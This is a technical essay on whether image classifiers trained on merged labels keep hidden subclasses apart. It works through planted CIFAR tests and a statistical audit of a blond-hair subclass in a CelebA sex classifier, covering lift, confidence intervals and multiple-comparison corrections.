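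A class can divide cleanly into subclasses even when the measure is close to zero. Suppose two classes have averages of −1 and 1 on a single feature. The second class combines airplanes, which average 1.05, and dogs, which average 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the first class has the same layout, the measure is about 0.0013, and each class looks like a dot on any plot of the whole dataset. Yet the airplane and dog averages are ten standard deviations apart.

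Yang and colleagues found this kind of structure in Coarse CIFAR-10, their version of the dataset with five merged pairs. To measure how much of the original division had survived, they

1. trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on the five merged labels;
2. reduced its feature vectors to two numbers with t-SNE, which draws a map that keeps near neighbours together;
3. cut each class's map into two clusters with k-means, which places a set number of centres and gives each point to the nearest;
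4. trained a linear classifier on the original feature vectors to predict these ten cluster labels; and
5. tested it on new images, using whichever pairing of clusters with categories gave the highest score.

It reached about 93 per cent on the ten-category test set, roughly what the same network achieves when it trains on all ten labels.

The gap between this and the 64.6 per cent on CIFAR-2x5 exaggerates the difference between the methods. Guessing within the right pair would already give 50 per cent here, and the clustering step was given the number of clusters, two. Even if all the errors (7 per cent) were wrong choices within a pair, the formula for label bits would give 0.63 bits out of a possible 1, while the best CIFAR-2x5 run got 0.94 out of 2.32. The clusters in Coarse CIFAR-10 were cleaner, but there was less label information to recover. A t-SNE map also discards the overall scale,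 so a gap that is tiny in feature space can look wide on the map. This makes the map useful for finding fine structure but misleading about its size.

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 category into two labels, so that half the cats were "cat 1" and half "cat 2", for 20 labels in all. Early in training, the feature vectors formed 10 groups that matched the real categories. Later they moved towards 20 groups that matched the labels, although traces of the 10 remained. Nothing visible distinguishes "cat 1" from "cat 2", so a network trained on such labels can form tight, well-separated groups of training images that have no meaning.

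### Whether the structure lasts

In Coarse CIFAR-10, the ten-category structure also appeared before the five-class structure, then weakened without disappearing. Later work makes the ten-category structure look more fragile. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small language models on artificial sequences such as "768 dark-red small-circle", with the label "red circle". Two colours and four shapes gave eight labels. The labels do not show that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

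Early in training, however, the models' vectors reflected shared colours and shapes. In the larger models this similarity then faded, and by 10,000 passes the vectors for the eight labels were closer to equally spaced. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine structure in image classifiers is also temporary. But they studied similarities between classes, while planted subclasses concern differences within a class, and their dataset had only 800 examples. They also found that the structure could remain visible in earlier layers after it had weakened near the output.

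On harder image datasets, training may never get that far. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet. In *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) proved that a three-layer network with very wide layers has little within-class variation when the training loss is small and further training would hardly change it. The remaining loss limits how much variation can be left. Their theory takes the input data into account, unlike most earlier theory of neural collapse.

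With fairly little effort, an auditor can save the network at several points during training and cluster its features at each one, ideally from more than one layer. A subclass that appears at pass 20 and is gone at pass 300 was real, but it is weak evidence about the finished classifier.

Even this won't help with VGG, where Yang and colleagues found no separation at any stage they examined, including pass 20. They have no explanation for the result. Good enough labels and images therefore don't guarantee that a network will keep the planted categories apart.

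### When the merged categories are alike

The pairs in Coarse CIFAR-10 and the two classes in CIFAR-2x5 are unnatural groupings. CIFAR-100 allows a fairer test because its 100 categories are officially grouped into 20 superclasses of five related categories. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the superclasses and drew a t-SNE map of each superclass.

On the maps, bicycles stayed mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, and the separations that did appear were less clear than in Coarse CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues merged the same 100 categories into 20 random groups of five, the categories separated much better. The images, the number of categories and the type of network were the same, so the difference is most likely due to how similar the merged categories were.

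They judged these results from the maps, without a recovery rate like the 93 per cent for Coarse CIFAR-10. The pattern still makes sense to a person, because a bicycle looks more like a motorcycle than like a bus. This suggests that the differences a network keeps are often ones people would call large, which is mildly encouraging for interpretation but discouraging for anyone who hopes to find small differences.

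A simulation with artificial data gave the same result. Yang and colleagues generated points in eight clusters and merged them into four classes, two of which combined clusters with nearby centres. They divided the average squared distance between points from different clusters of the same class by the average squared distance between points in the same cluster. A ratio of 1 means the network no longer separates the clusters. The ratio rose clearly above 1 only when the merged clusters differed enough in the original data.

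Some evidence suggests that coarse labels do less damage than this implies. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, divided ImageNet into between 2 and 64 broad classes by splitting it along the main directions of variation in another network's features. Networks trained on as few as eight such classes matched people's judgments of object similarity better than networks trained on all 1,000 categories. But the measure pools comparisons between all kinds of objects, so a network could score well by separating animals from tools without separating crabs from lobsters.

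How the coarse labels were defined also mattered. When Mehta and Bonner assigned them by raw pixel statistics, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, the trained networks matched human and macaque brain responses less well than an untrained network did.

### Why a network might keep categories apart

Yang and colleagues proved that separation occurs in one simplified case. The data come from four round clouds of points whose centres lie in perpendicular directions at equal distances from the origin. Two clouds are labelled +1 and two are labelled −1, and a network with one hidden layer is trained on these labels by gradient descent. After a suitable number of steps, with high probability, the hidden-layer vectors of two points from the same cloud are much closer together than those of two points from different clouds with the same label. This happens because the hidden units align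 more strongly with the centres of the clouds than with the random variation of individual points.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions. It needs far more dimensions than examples. In the sample settings Yang and colleagues give, 100 examples would have about 1.8 million numbers each. The assumption of perpendicular centres is a bigger problem for faces, because it means that two clouds with the same label have no direction in common. That is reasonable for airplanes and dogs, but it fits blond and dark-haired women poorly, because their photographs share nearly all the features that identify the subject as a woman.

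*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) models classes in which every image contains a common feature and each subclass adds a feature of its own. Training on class labels strengthens the units that detect the common feature much faster than those that detect subclass features, because the common feature is present in every image of the class. If there are *k* subclasses, the units for a subclass's own feature end up weaker by a factor of roughly *k*. With ten equally common hair colours, a network trained on "female" would detect whatever all women's photographs share about ten times as strongly as any one colour. The model is theoretical and the factor shouldn't be taken literally, but the model fits the CIFAR-100 results well. Airplanes and dogs have no common feature, so a network has to detect both to give them the same label, whereas it can label bicycles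 and motorcycles by detecting the two wheels and frame they share.

Sohoni and colleagues argue that a difference in error rates between subclasses implies some separation in feature space. In their example, two subclasses have 100 images each, and the classifier gets 90 of the first and 60 of the second right. The first subclass makes up 60 per cent of the 150 correctly classified images, and the second makes up 80 per cent of the 50 misclassified ones. Splitting the class into right and wrong answers therefore partly recovers the subclasses without any clustering.

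The arithmetic is sound, but how much it offers depends on the size of the gap and of the groups:

| Images in each subclass | Accuracy | Share of the wrong answers from the less accurate subclass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 90% and 60% | 80% |
| 950 and 50 | 90% and 60% | 17% |
| 100 and 100 | 99% and 98% | 67%, but only 3 images |

In the middle row, the rare subclass makes up 5 per cent of the class and 17 per cent of the errors, so a cluster of errors would still be mostly ordinary cases. In the last row, 197 of the 200 images are in the "right" group, which is almost evenly mixed. The argument works best for subclasses that a classifier handles badly, the kind GEORGE was designed to find. It barely applies to hair colour in a classifier that recognises blond and dark-haired women equally well.

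### Many splits of the same images

Even if a network keeps every difference in its features, a method that forms only a few subclasses must favour some differences over others. Suppose a class contains equal numbers of smiling blond, unsmiling blond, smiling dark-haired and unsmiling dark-haired women, and the four groups form the corners of a square in feature space. A method could divide the class into two subclasses of equal size, keeping each group whole, by hair, by smile, or diagonally, with smiling blondes and unsmiling dark-haired women together. All three divisions fit the label "female" equally well.

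A subclass head with two outputs can't produce the diagonal split, because its scores are weighted sums of the features, which makes the border between the two subclasses a straight line. But nothing in the square favours splitting by hair over splitting by smiles. If the square were slightly longer in one direction, the result would probably depend on which direction that was. Otherwise, it would probably depend on the random seed.

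Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the separate factors behind a set of images, such as colour and position, cannot be recovered without labels unless there are inductive biases in both the model and the data. Inductive biases are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. In their experiments, they also could not identify the successful models without some supervision. Class labels are a form of supervision, but they don't describe differences within a class, so the same problem should apply to subclasses.

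Specialists in clustering have long made the same point. *Clustering* (2018) calls it an ill-defined problem, because a dataset alone does not settle which clustering is correct. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) argues that a good clustering depends on the purpose, and that researchers should state what kind of clusters they need before they compare methods. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) sets out a theorem by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, who showed that no clustering method can have all of three apparently modest properties:

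- scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number changes nothing;
- richness: for any division of the points, some set of distances would produce it;
- consistency: moving points closer within clusters and further apart between them leaves the clusters as they were.

A subclass head limits the structure it can represent, because it fixes the number of subclasses in advance and pushes them towards equal size. These constraints do no harm in CIFAR-2x5, where each class has exactly five equally common categories. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that using the same number of subclasses as categories makes the task easier. Attributes usually won't fit the preset number or the equal sizes.

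The planted tests are still evidence about inductive biases. If many splits are possible and networks keep finding something close to the original categories, then the networks, the training and the images together must favour that kind of split. The VGG result suggests that the design of the network contributes to this bias. But the bias has to be measured for each kind of difference, because networks that tend to separate airplanes from dogs may not tend to separate hair colours over, say, backgrounds.

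Networks can also detect differences that people would not notice. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) re-examined a task in which a network has to say which of three large web collections a photograph came from, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Earlier researchers had reported an accuracy of 84.7 per cent for a network and 45.4 per cent for 20 human experts, and a network with only 7,000 weights had reached 72.4 per cent. Saleknia and Sabokrou attributed much of the networks' accuracy to image resolution, which differs between the collections and leaves faint traces even after every picture is resized to the same dimensions. When they clustered features from DINOv2, a general-purpose network whose training discourages it from relying on such traces, the clusters matched the collections barely better than chance. A face dataset gathered from many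 websites could contain similar traces, and a subclass based on them would look to a person like a random set of women.

A low recovery rate is ambiguous for the same reasons. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) used 42 datasets, 30 of which came with a "true" classification. It warns that such classes may not match any pattern a method could find in the data, and that a clustering which disagrees with them can be more scientifically interesting than one that reproduces them. A network that divided cats, birds and deer by background would fail the CIFAR-2x5 test, but its subclasses might still be easy to describe.

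### From merged categories to attributes

Planted tests show that a network can recover categories it has no labels for, but the test conditions differ from those in a class like "female" in almost every way that should matter. The merged categories have little in common, so the network needs to detect each of them to get the class right. They are also equally common and, unlike most attributes, mutually exclusive, and the experimenter knows how many there are.

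Hair colour has none of these advantages. A classifier can recognise a woman without identifying her hair colour, and hair colour is only one of dozens of differences that the ten subclasses could reflect. The closest planted test used CIFAR-100's natural superclasses, and the most similar categories stayed mixed.

Hair colour could make a bigger difference in feature space than its importance to the class would suggest, because hair covers a large part of many portraits and its colour is easy to detect. Hair colour is also correlated with sex in CelebA, so detecting it can help a male/female classifier. A planted test can't settle how much these factors matter. But the label "female" already merges blond and dark-haired women, and CelebA records hair colour, so researchers can count each group directly.

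## Blond hair in the subclasses of a face classifier

Müller and colleagues made such a count for a male/female classifier and present it in a single bar chart. It is their main evidence that subclasses can match attributes outside the planted tests. The chart is suggestive, but the paper doesn't give several numbers needed to judge a bar, such as the size of the subclass and the height the bar could have reached.

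### The 2020 experiment

The network was a ResNet-20, as in the CIFAR-2x5 test. It learned to predict CelebA's "Male" label and had a subclass head with ten subclasses for each sex. Over three runs, it misclassified an average of 1.51 per cent of faces (± 0.04), which would be about 300 of CelebA's 19,867 validation images.

The chart has 20 bars, ten for the female subclasses followed by ten for the male ones. Each bar shows the attribute proportion for blond hair, which is the share of the subclass's validation images labeled "Blond Hair". A dashed line marks the average for each sex, and the women's line is higher. The figure also includes example photographs from subclasses 0 and 8, both female.

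Müller and colleagues claim more strongly in some places than in others that the subclasses have semantic meaning. In the results section, they write that some of the labelled attributes have a matching subclass. In the introduction, they call the subclasses "highly correlated" with labels the network was not trained on. The chart supports the weaker claim, and only for blond hair. They give no table for the other 38 attributes, so a reader can't tell whether blond hair was typical or the clearest case.

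The paper also has no significance test for the bars and doesn't report whether all three runs produced a blond subclass. CIFAR-2x5 is the only dataset for which it reports how evenly the network used its subclasses.

The lack of a comparison split is a more serious gap. Blond hair makes part of a photograph lighter, so sorting the women by the average colour of their pictures might also produce a group with many blondes. If it did, a tall bar would be poor evidence that the network had learned anything about hair from training on sex labels. An auditor could repeat the count on a colour-based split, on clusters from an untrained network and on a random split, all with the same subclass sizes.

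Müller and colleagues then trained a smaller network, an AlexNet, in three ways. It misclassified 2.05 per cent of faces (± 0.07) when it learned from the labels alone, 1.83 per cent (± 0.05) when it also copied the larger network's class probabilities, and 1.70 per cent (± 0.12) when it copied the subclass probabilities instead. The 0.13-point improvement from class to subclass probabilities is only slightly larger than the spread over three runs. Müller and colleagues only speculate that the semantic split explains it. Loo and colleagues also judge their splits by this kind of gain. As in CIFAR-2x5, it is poor evidence that the subclasses match attributes.

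### Counting blond women in a subclass

The calculation needs CelebA's attribute labels and the network's scores for images it did not train on:

1. Take all the held-out images of one class, for example the women.
2. Assign each image to whichever of the ten female subclasses has the highest score.
3. Count the women in each subclass, and the blond women among them.

In step 2, an auditor could instead pick the highest score among all 20 subclasses, but then misclassified images would appear in the wrong half of the chart. This hardly affects the women's bars, but it can distort the men's. An average male subclass would have about 846 validation images, 18 of them blond. If 150 women, 38 of them blond, were mistaken for men and all landed in one such subclass, its blond share would rise from 2 per cent to almost 6 per cent, although the number of blond men hadn't changed. The paper doesn't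 state which rule its chart follows.

Let $n$ be the number of women and $n_a$ the number of blond women. Let $n_k$ be the number of women in subclass $k$ and $n_{k,a}$ the number of blond women in it. Then

$$\text{attribute proportion}=\frac{n_{k,a}}{n_k},\qquad \text{base rate}=\frac{n_a}{n},$$

$$\text{lift}=\frac{n_{k,a}/n_k}{n_a/n},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{n_{k,a}}{n_a}.$$

The base rate is the blond share of the whole class. Lift is the blond share of the subclass divided by the base rate, so a lift of 2 means blond women are twice as common in the subclass as among all women. Coverage is the share of all blond women who are in the subclass.

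*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that CelebA's official training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 show blond men, the smallest group. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists the size of every group in all three official parts of the dataset. Both papers train networks on the reverse task, with hair colour as the class and sex as the hidden attribute, but the group sizes are the same for both tasks.

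| Part of CelebA | Women | Blond women | Men | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 94,509 | 22,880 (24.2%) | 68,261 | 1,387 (2.0%) |
| Validation | 11,409 | 2,874 (25.2%) | 8,458 | 182 (2.2%) |
| Test | 12,247 | 2,480 (20.2%) | 7,715 | 180 (2.3%) |

The other women are "not blond", meaning they lack the "Blond Hair" label. Sagawa and colleagues call this group "dark", but it also includes women with grey hair.

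The four subclasses below are invented to show the arithmetic. They use the training counts because these are the largest, although a real check should use held-out images. The first, second and fourth each contain a tenth of their class.

| Invented subclass | Images | Blond | Attribute proportion | Lift | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, women | 9,451 | 5,671 | 60% | 2.5 | 25% |
| B, women | 9,451 | 2,505 | 26.5% | 1.09 | 11% |
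| C, women | 95 | 95 | 100% | 4.1 | 0.4% |
| D, men | 6,826 | 819 | 12% | 5.9 | 59% |

For subclass A, the lift is 0.60 / 0.242, or 2.5. The coverage is 5,671 / 22,880, or 25 per cent, so three quarters of the blond women are in other subclasses. Someone who saw a random selection of photographs from subclass A would probably describe it as blond, although two in five of the women in it are not.

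Subclass C has the highest attribute proportion but the lowest coverage. A label such as "the blond subclass" would be accurate for every image in it and would miss 99.6 per cent of blond women. This matters for clustering methods that can produce very small groups. With subclasses of equal size, coverage adds nothing to lift, because rearranging the formulas gives

$$\text{coverage}=\text{lift}\times\frac{n_k}{n}.$$

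If every subclass holds a tenth of the class, coverage is always a tenth of the lift.

Lift is also awkward for comparing splits with different numbers of subclasses. Vu, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *The index lift in data mining has a close relationship*, compare it with relative risk, a measure from medical research. Here, relative risk would be the blond share inside the subclass divided by the blond share in the rest of the class. For subclass A, this is 60 per cent divided by 20.2 per cent, or 3.0. Lift is lower because its denominator is the whole class, including the subclass itself. If $R$ is the relative risk and $s$ the subclass's share of the class, then

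$$\text{lift}=\frac{R}{1+s(R-1)}.$$

A relative risk of 3 gives a lift of 2.5 when the subclass is a tenth of the class, but only 1.5 when it is half. An auditor who compares a split into two subclasses with a split into ten should therefore report relative risk as well, because lift alone understates how strongly the larger subclasses are associated with blond hair.

### The base rate of the class

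The base rate has to come from the class that the network divided. Across the whole training set, 14.9 per cent of the images are blond, but this figure averages a class with many blondes and one with very few. Relative to that figure, a typical group of women, 24.2 per cent of them blond, would have a lift of 1.6. All ten female subclasses could have this lift even if the network had assigned women to them at random.

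Using the wrong base rate can reverse a conclusion. A female subclass that is 20 per cent blond has a lift of 1.3 against the dataset but 0.8 against the other women, so blond hair is less common in it than among women generally. Subclass D, which is male, is 12 per cent blond, which is below the dataset's average but almost six times the rate among men in general. Müller and colleagues' chart makes the right comparison, because its dashed lines show the average for each class.

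The base rate should also come from the same split of CelebA as the subclass. A test-set subclass of women with 24.2 per cent blondes would match the training average but have a lift of 1.2 over the test-set average.

### How far chance could move a bar

If each image were an independent draw, the standard error of an attribute proportion $p$ in a subclass of $n_k$ images would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_k}},$$

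and an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either side of $p$. For subclass A, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/9451}$, or 0.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 59 to 61 per cent. Dividing both ends by the base rate gives an interval of about 2.44 to 2.52 for the lift. This treats the base rate as fixed, which is reasonable because it is a count over the whole class.

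The formula works badly when the subclass is small or the proportion is close to 0 or 100 per cent. For subclass C, which is 100 per cent blond, it would give a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With $z=1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n_k}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n_k}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n_k^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n_k}}.$$

For a subclass of four women, two of them blond, the interval runs from 15 to 85 per cent. The subclass's lift is 2.1, almost as high as subclass A's, but the base rate is well within the interval. Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, studied the same weakness in shopping data. They simulated purchases with no associations between products and found that lift was poor at filtering out random noise. Reports of lift should therefore always include a count or an interval.

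Large subclasses have the opposite problem, because tiny differences become statistically significant. The standard error for testing a subclass against its class should use the base rate, because the test compares the subclass with a random group drawn from that class. For subclass B, this gives $\sqrt{0.242\times0.758/9451}$, or 0.44 points. Its 26.5 per cent is 2.3 points above the base rate, or about five standard errors. A random group would differ by this much about once in five million tries.

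Yet an auditor learns almost nothing about whether a woman is blond from knowing that she is in subclass B. The subclass contains 2,505 blond women, while a random tenth of the class would contain about 2,288. That is 26 or 27 blond women in every 100 instead of 24, so "not blond" is still the best guess for each of them. The difference is statistically significant mostly because the subclass has so many images. In a validation subclass of about 1,141 women, the same gap of 2.3 points would be less than two standard errors.

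### Twenty photographs of the same person

These calculations assume that the images are independent, but Liu and colleagues collected about 20 photographs of each person in CelebA. A woman who is blond in one photograph is likely to be blond in the next, so 20 photographs of her provide much less information about hair than photographs of 20 different women.

Blond women make up 25.2 per cent of the women in CelebA's validation set and 20.2 per cent of those in its test set. If the images were independent, this gap would be about nine standard errors, far too large for chance. But Liu and colleagues divided the dataset by person, with 8,000 people in the training set and 1,000 in each of the other two. The validation and test sets therefore contain only about 600 women each, and a random division of people can easily put more blondes in one than in the other. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest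 that the parts of CelebA were probably formed at random and so have similar proportions of each group, but random division does not ensure this with so few people.

In the worst case, each woman's photographs all show the same hair colour and all fall in the same subclass. The effective number of observations then falls by a factor of 20, and standard errors grow by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The interval for subclass A widens to 56 to 64 per cent, still far above the base rate. Subclass B's difference from the base rate falls from five standard errors to 1.2, which is too small to count as evidence.

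The worst case also shows roughly how tall a bar could be by chance. If a network grouped photographs by person and ignored hair, a validation subclass would contain about 57 women, and its standard error would be 5.7 points. The highest of ten random values is typically about 1.5 standard errors above the average, so the tallest of the ten female bars would be around 34 per cent, compared with a class average of 25. The true figure is lower because women change their hair and a network would not keep every person's photographs together. Still, a bar in the low thirties would not be enough to show that a network had formed a blond subclass.

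The problem is worse for men because the validation set has only 182 photographs of blond men. If each man appeared in 20 photographs, about nine men could account for all of them. A male subclass with an unusually high share of blonds might reflect the faces, lighting or clothes of a few individuals.

An auditor can get a more accurate interval by resampling people instead of images:

1. Draw as many people as there are in the held-out class, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
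2. Take all the photographs of each person drawn.
3. Recompute the attribute proportion, the base rate and the lift.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and keep the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the lifts.

This method, a bootstrap, requires knowing which photographs show the same person. MMLAB releases those identity labels on request, for research only.

A more recent CelebA study, *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026), tested more fully what a classifier for "Smiling" had encoded about the other 39 attributes. It used 2,000 bootstrap samples for its intervals and 2,000 random permutations for its significance tests, and corrected the results for testing 39 attributes. The same methods would suit Müller and colleagues' chart, but they would not remove the effect of wrong attribute labels, which *Reproducibility study on how to find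 Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions as a known problem with CelebA.

Resampling people also leaves out differences between training runs. Sohoni and colleagues trained five networks on CelebA for each method and reported the average result, plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of five. With so few runs, 2.78 would be a better multiplier than 1.96.

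Subclass numbers are arbitrary, so averaging "subclass 3" over five networks would be meaningless. An auditor could instead average the blond share of each network's most blond subclass. Selecting the highest share inflates this figure, but the auditor can easily correct for that by choosing the subclass using half of the held-out people and measuring its blond share on the other half.

### Ceilings set by subclass size

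A subclass cannot contain more blond women than it has members, or more than the whole class has. Let $b$ be the base rate and $s$ the share of the class that falls in the subclass. Dividing both limits by the size of the subclass, and then by the number of blond women, gives

$$\text{attribute proportion}\le\min\!\left(1,\frac{b}{s}\right),\qquad \text{coverage}\le\min\!\left(1,\frac{s}{b}\right),$$

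$$\text{lift}\le\frac{1}{\max(s,b)}.$$

The auxiliary loss pushes subclasses towards equal size, so $s$ should be near 0.1 when there are ten subclasses. The ceilings below are calculated from the training counts.

| Subclass with a tenth of the class | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attribute proportion | 100% | 20% |
| Highest coverage | 41% | 100% |
| Highest lift | 4.1 | 10 |

A subclass with a tenth of the men has 6,826 images. Even if it included all 1,387 blond men, four out of five of its images would show a man who isn't blond. With the validation counts, the blond share could reach at most about 21.5 per cent. A subclass that contained every blond man would therefore appear as a low bar in a chart that puts both sexes on one axis. A subclass with a tenth of the women has 9,451 images, so even if all of them showed blond women, it would cover only 41 per cent of the 22,880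 blond women.

Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, discuss the same limit on lift for shopping data. In their example, two rules both have a lift of 1.95, but the highest possible lift is 2 for the first and 10 for the second. They rescale lift to show where it lies between its lowest and highest possible values, which gives about 0.98 for the first rule and 0.20 for the second. The lowest possible lift for blond hair is zero in a tenth of the women or a tenth of the men, so the rescaled value is the lift divided by its highest possible value. It is 0.60 for subclass A, which is female and 60 per cent blond, and 0.59 for subclass D, which is male and 12 per cent blond, so the two are about equally close to their limits.

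Lift also works poorly for very common attributes. If 95 per cent of a class had some attribute, lift could not exceed about 1.05, and a subclass with a tenth of the class would be at least 50 per cent positive even if it contained every image without the attribute. It's better to measure lift for the images that lack the attribute. A subclass of the same size that contained all of them would then have a lift of 10.

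The ceilings in the table assume that the subclasses are equal in size, and finding the exact ceiling for each bar would require their actual sizes. Subclass use in CIFAR-2x5 looked nearly even, with an entropy of 3.19 bits, but the entropy would be almost the same if five subclasses each held 14 per cent of the images and the other five each held 6 per cent. If the ten male subclasses in CelebA varied this much in size, blond men could make up at most about 14 per cent of each larger subclass and 35 per cent of each smaller one. A subclass with 2 per cent of the men could consist entirely of blond men.

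Methods without a size constraint can largely avoid these ceilings. Luo and colleagues looked for men among blond faces and women among the others by dividing 182,637 images into 1,089 clusters. The average cluster had about 168 images, so the 1,569 blond men could fill several clusters by themselves.

### What a low bar leaves open

Blond women make up 24.2 per cent of the class, so they must occupy at least three of the ten equal-sized subclasses. If a network sorted women perfectly by hair colour, two subclasses could be 100 per cent blond, a third 42 per cent and the other seven zero. Alternatively, it could form four subclasses like A, each 60 per cent blond. Together these would contain 99 per cent of all blond women, although each would cover only 25 per cent. An auditor who looks only at the subclass with the highest blond share would miss this, so it helps to rank the subclasses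 by that share and add up their coverage from the top.

All ten bars could also be exactly at the base rate even if the network detects hair colour perfectly. This would happen if the network divided women by, for example, head angle and background colour, and blond women were equally common in every group. A flat chart shows that the subclasses don't separate women by hair colour, but the feature vectors may still contain that information, because the subclass scores only summarise them. Müller and colleagues point out that the step from features to subclasses can remove information.

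*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* uses a simple example to show that a classifier's features can contain information its predictions don't use. The researchers took a trained "Smiling" classifier, appended another CelebA attribute to its feature vector, and extended the final layer so that it gave the attribute zero weight. The predictions stayed the same, but a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads only the feature vector, could now recover the attribute. Because the researchers built the example to produce this result, it shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. A subclass head could likewise give hair colour no weight in any of its ten scores.

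A male/female classifier may encode blond hair, since it is about twelve times as common among CelebA's women as among its men. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined six concepts in a classifier built on CLIP and found that three of them, "blondes", "bearded" and "glasses", were significantly associated with its gender predictions. But CLIP learned from captions, whereas Müller and colleagues' network was trained only on sex labels, so their network may encode hair colour less clearly.

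An auditor who finds only low bars can train a linear probe to predict blond hair from the feature vectors of some of the women, then test it on others. The probe doesn't sort images into a fixed number of groups, so the ceilings don't apply to it. If it does much better than a probe on an untrained network's features, training the classifier has probably made hair colour easier to predict from the features, even though the ten subclasses don't reflect it.

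## Many attributes, correlated attributes and wrong labels

A search through CelebA will almost always find some attribute that seems to match some subclass. The dataset has 39 attributes besides "Male", and the network that Müller and colleagues trained had 20 subclasses, so a complete search requires 39 × 20 = 780 comparisons. Even if the subclasses had nothing to do with any attribute, an auditor using the usual 5 per cent significance threshold would expect about 39 matches by chance.

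### Searching through 780 comparisons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated its internal activity, layer by layer, with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the 5 per cent threshold, although the network had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

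The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here 0.05 / 780 is 0.000064, so a gap has to reach about 4.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. For a validation subclass of 1,141 women, that means a blond share about 5 points away from the class's 25.2 per cent. If repeated photographs of the same person increase the standard error as much as they could, it is 5.7 points, and the blond share has to reach about 48 per cent.

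Bonferroni's method keeps the chance of even one false match below 5 per cent, however the comparisons are related. It is stricter than it needs to be for CelebA, where "Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick" come close to being the same test twice. An auditor who can live with a few false matches can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the 780 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k* / 780.
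3. Accept the first *k* comparisons as matches.

If 100 comparisons pass, the cut-off is 0.0064, a hundred times looser than Bonferroni's. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the accepted matches should be false. Strictly, this guarantee covers tests that are independent or positively related. These tests don't quite meet that condition, because if one subclass has more than its share of blondes, the others together must have less than theirs.

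Neither correction stops the largest gap from being overestimated. The largest of 780 independent random values is typically about 3.2 standard errors above the average, so the best match looks impressive even in a meaningless split and looks better than it is in a good one. As with the most blond subclass, the auditor can address this by dividing the held-out people into halves, choosing the best attribute for each subclass on one half and measuring only those 20 pairs on the other.

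This doesn't make matches much easier to find. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni threshold drops to 3.0 standard errors, but using half the data makes each standard error 1.4 times as large, so the gap must still be about 4.3 full-data standard errors. If the auditor carries only one pair forward, the requirement falls to about 2.8. In either case, the auditor gets an estimate of the gap that the search hasn't inflated.

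The chart that Müller and colleagues published shows 20 comparisons, but if they picked blond hair because it was the clearest attribute, rather than choosing it in advance, those 20 were selected from 780.

### When hair colour comes along with the lighting

Correcting for 780 comparisons accounts for chance, but a large gap can still have a cause other than hair. Suppose 10,000 women are photographed in bright or dark conditions, and a network that doesn't use hair fills one subclass with bright photographs picked at random.

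| Group | Women | Blond | Blond share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright photographs | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% |
| Dark photographs | 6,000 | 780 | 13% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,380 | 23.8% |
| Subclass of 1,000 bright photographs | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The share of blond women in the subclass is 40 per cent, 16 points above the base rate, or 12 standard errors if the images are independent. That difference would remain significant after any correction for testing many attributes, and someone browsing the subclass would see a lot of blond hair. But 1,200 of the other 3,000 bright photographs (also 40 per cent) show blond women, so among bright photographs, blond women are no more common inside the subclass than outside it.

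Most subclasses would mix bright and dark photographs. The auditor can then work out the share that lighting alone would produce,

$$E_k=\sum_g \frac{n_{k,g}}{n_k}\,b_g,$$

where $n_{k,g}$ is the number of images in subclass *k* with lighting *g*, and $b_g$ is the blond share among all the women with that lighting. A subclass with 700 bright and 300 dark photographs should be 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 13 = 31.9 per cent blond. If it is actually 45 per cent blond, 13 of the 21 points by which it exceeds the base rate are left for hair colour, or for something else that goes with it.

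Two bands of brightness are probably too few. Suppose half of the bright photographs are very bright and 50 per cent blond, and the other half are fairly bright and 30 per cent blond. A subclass drawn at random from the very bright ones would have a blond share 10 points above the average for all bright photographs, even though it was chosen without regard to hair colour. Using ten bands would show that the difference comes from brightness.

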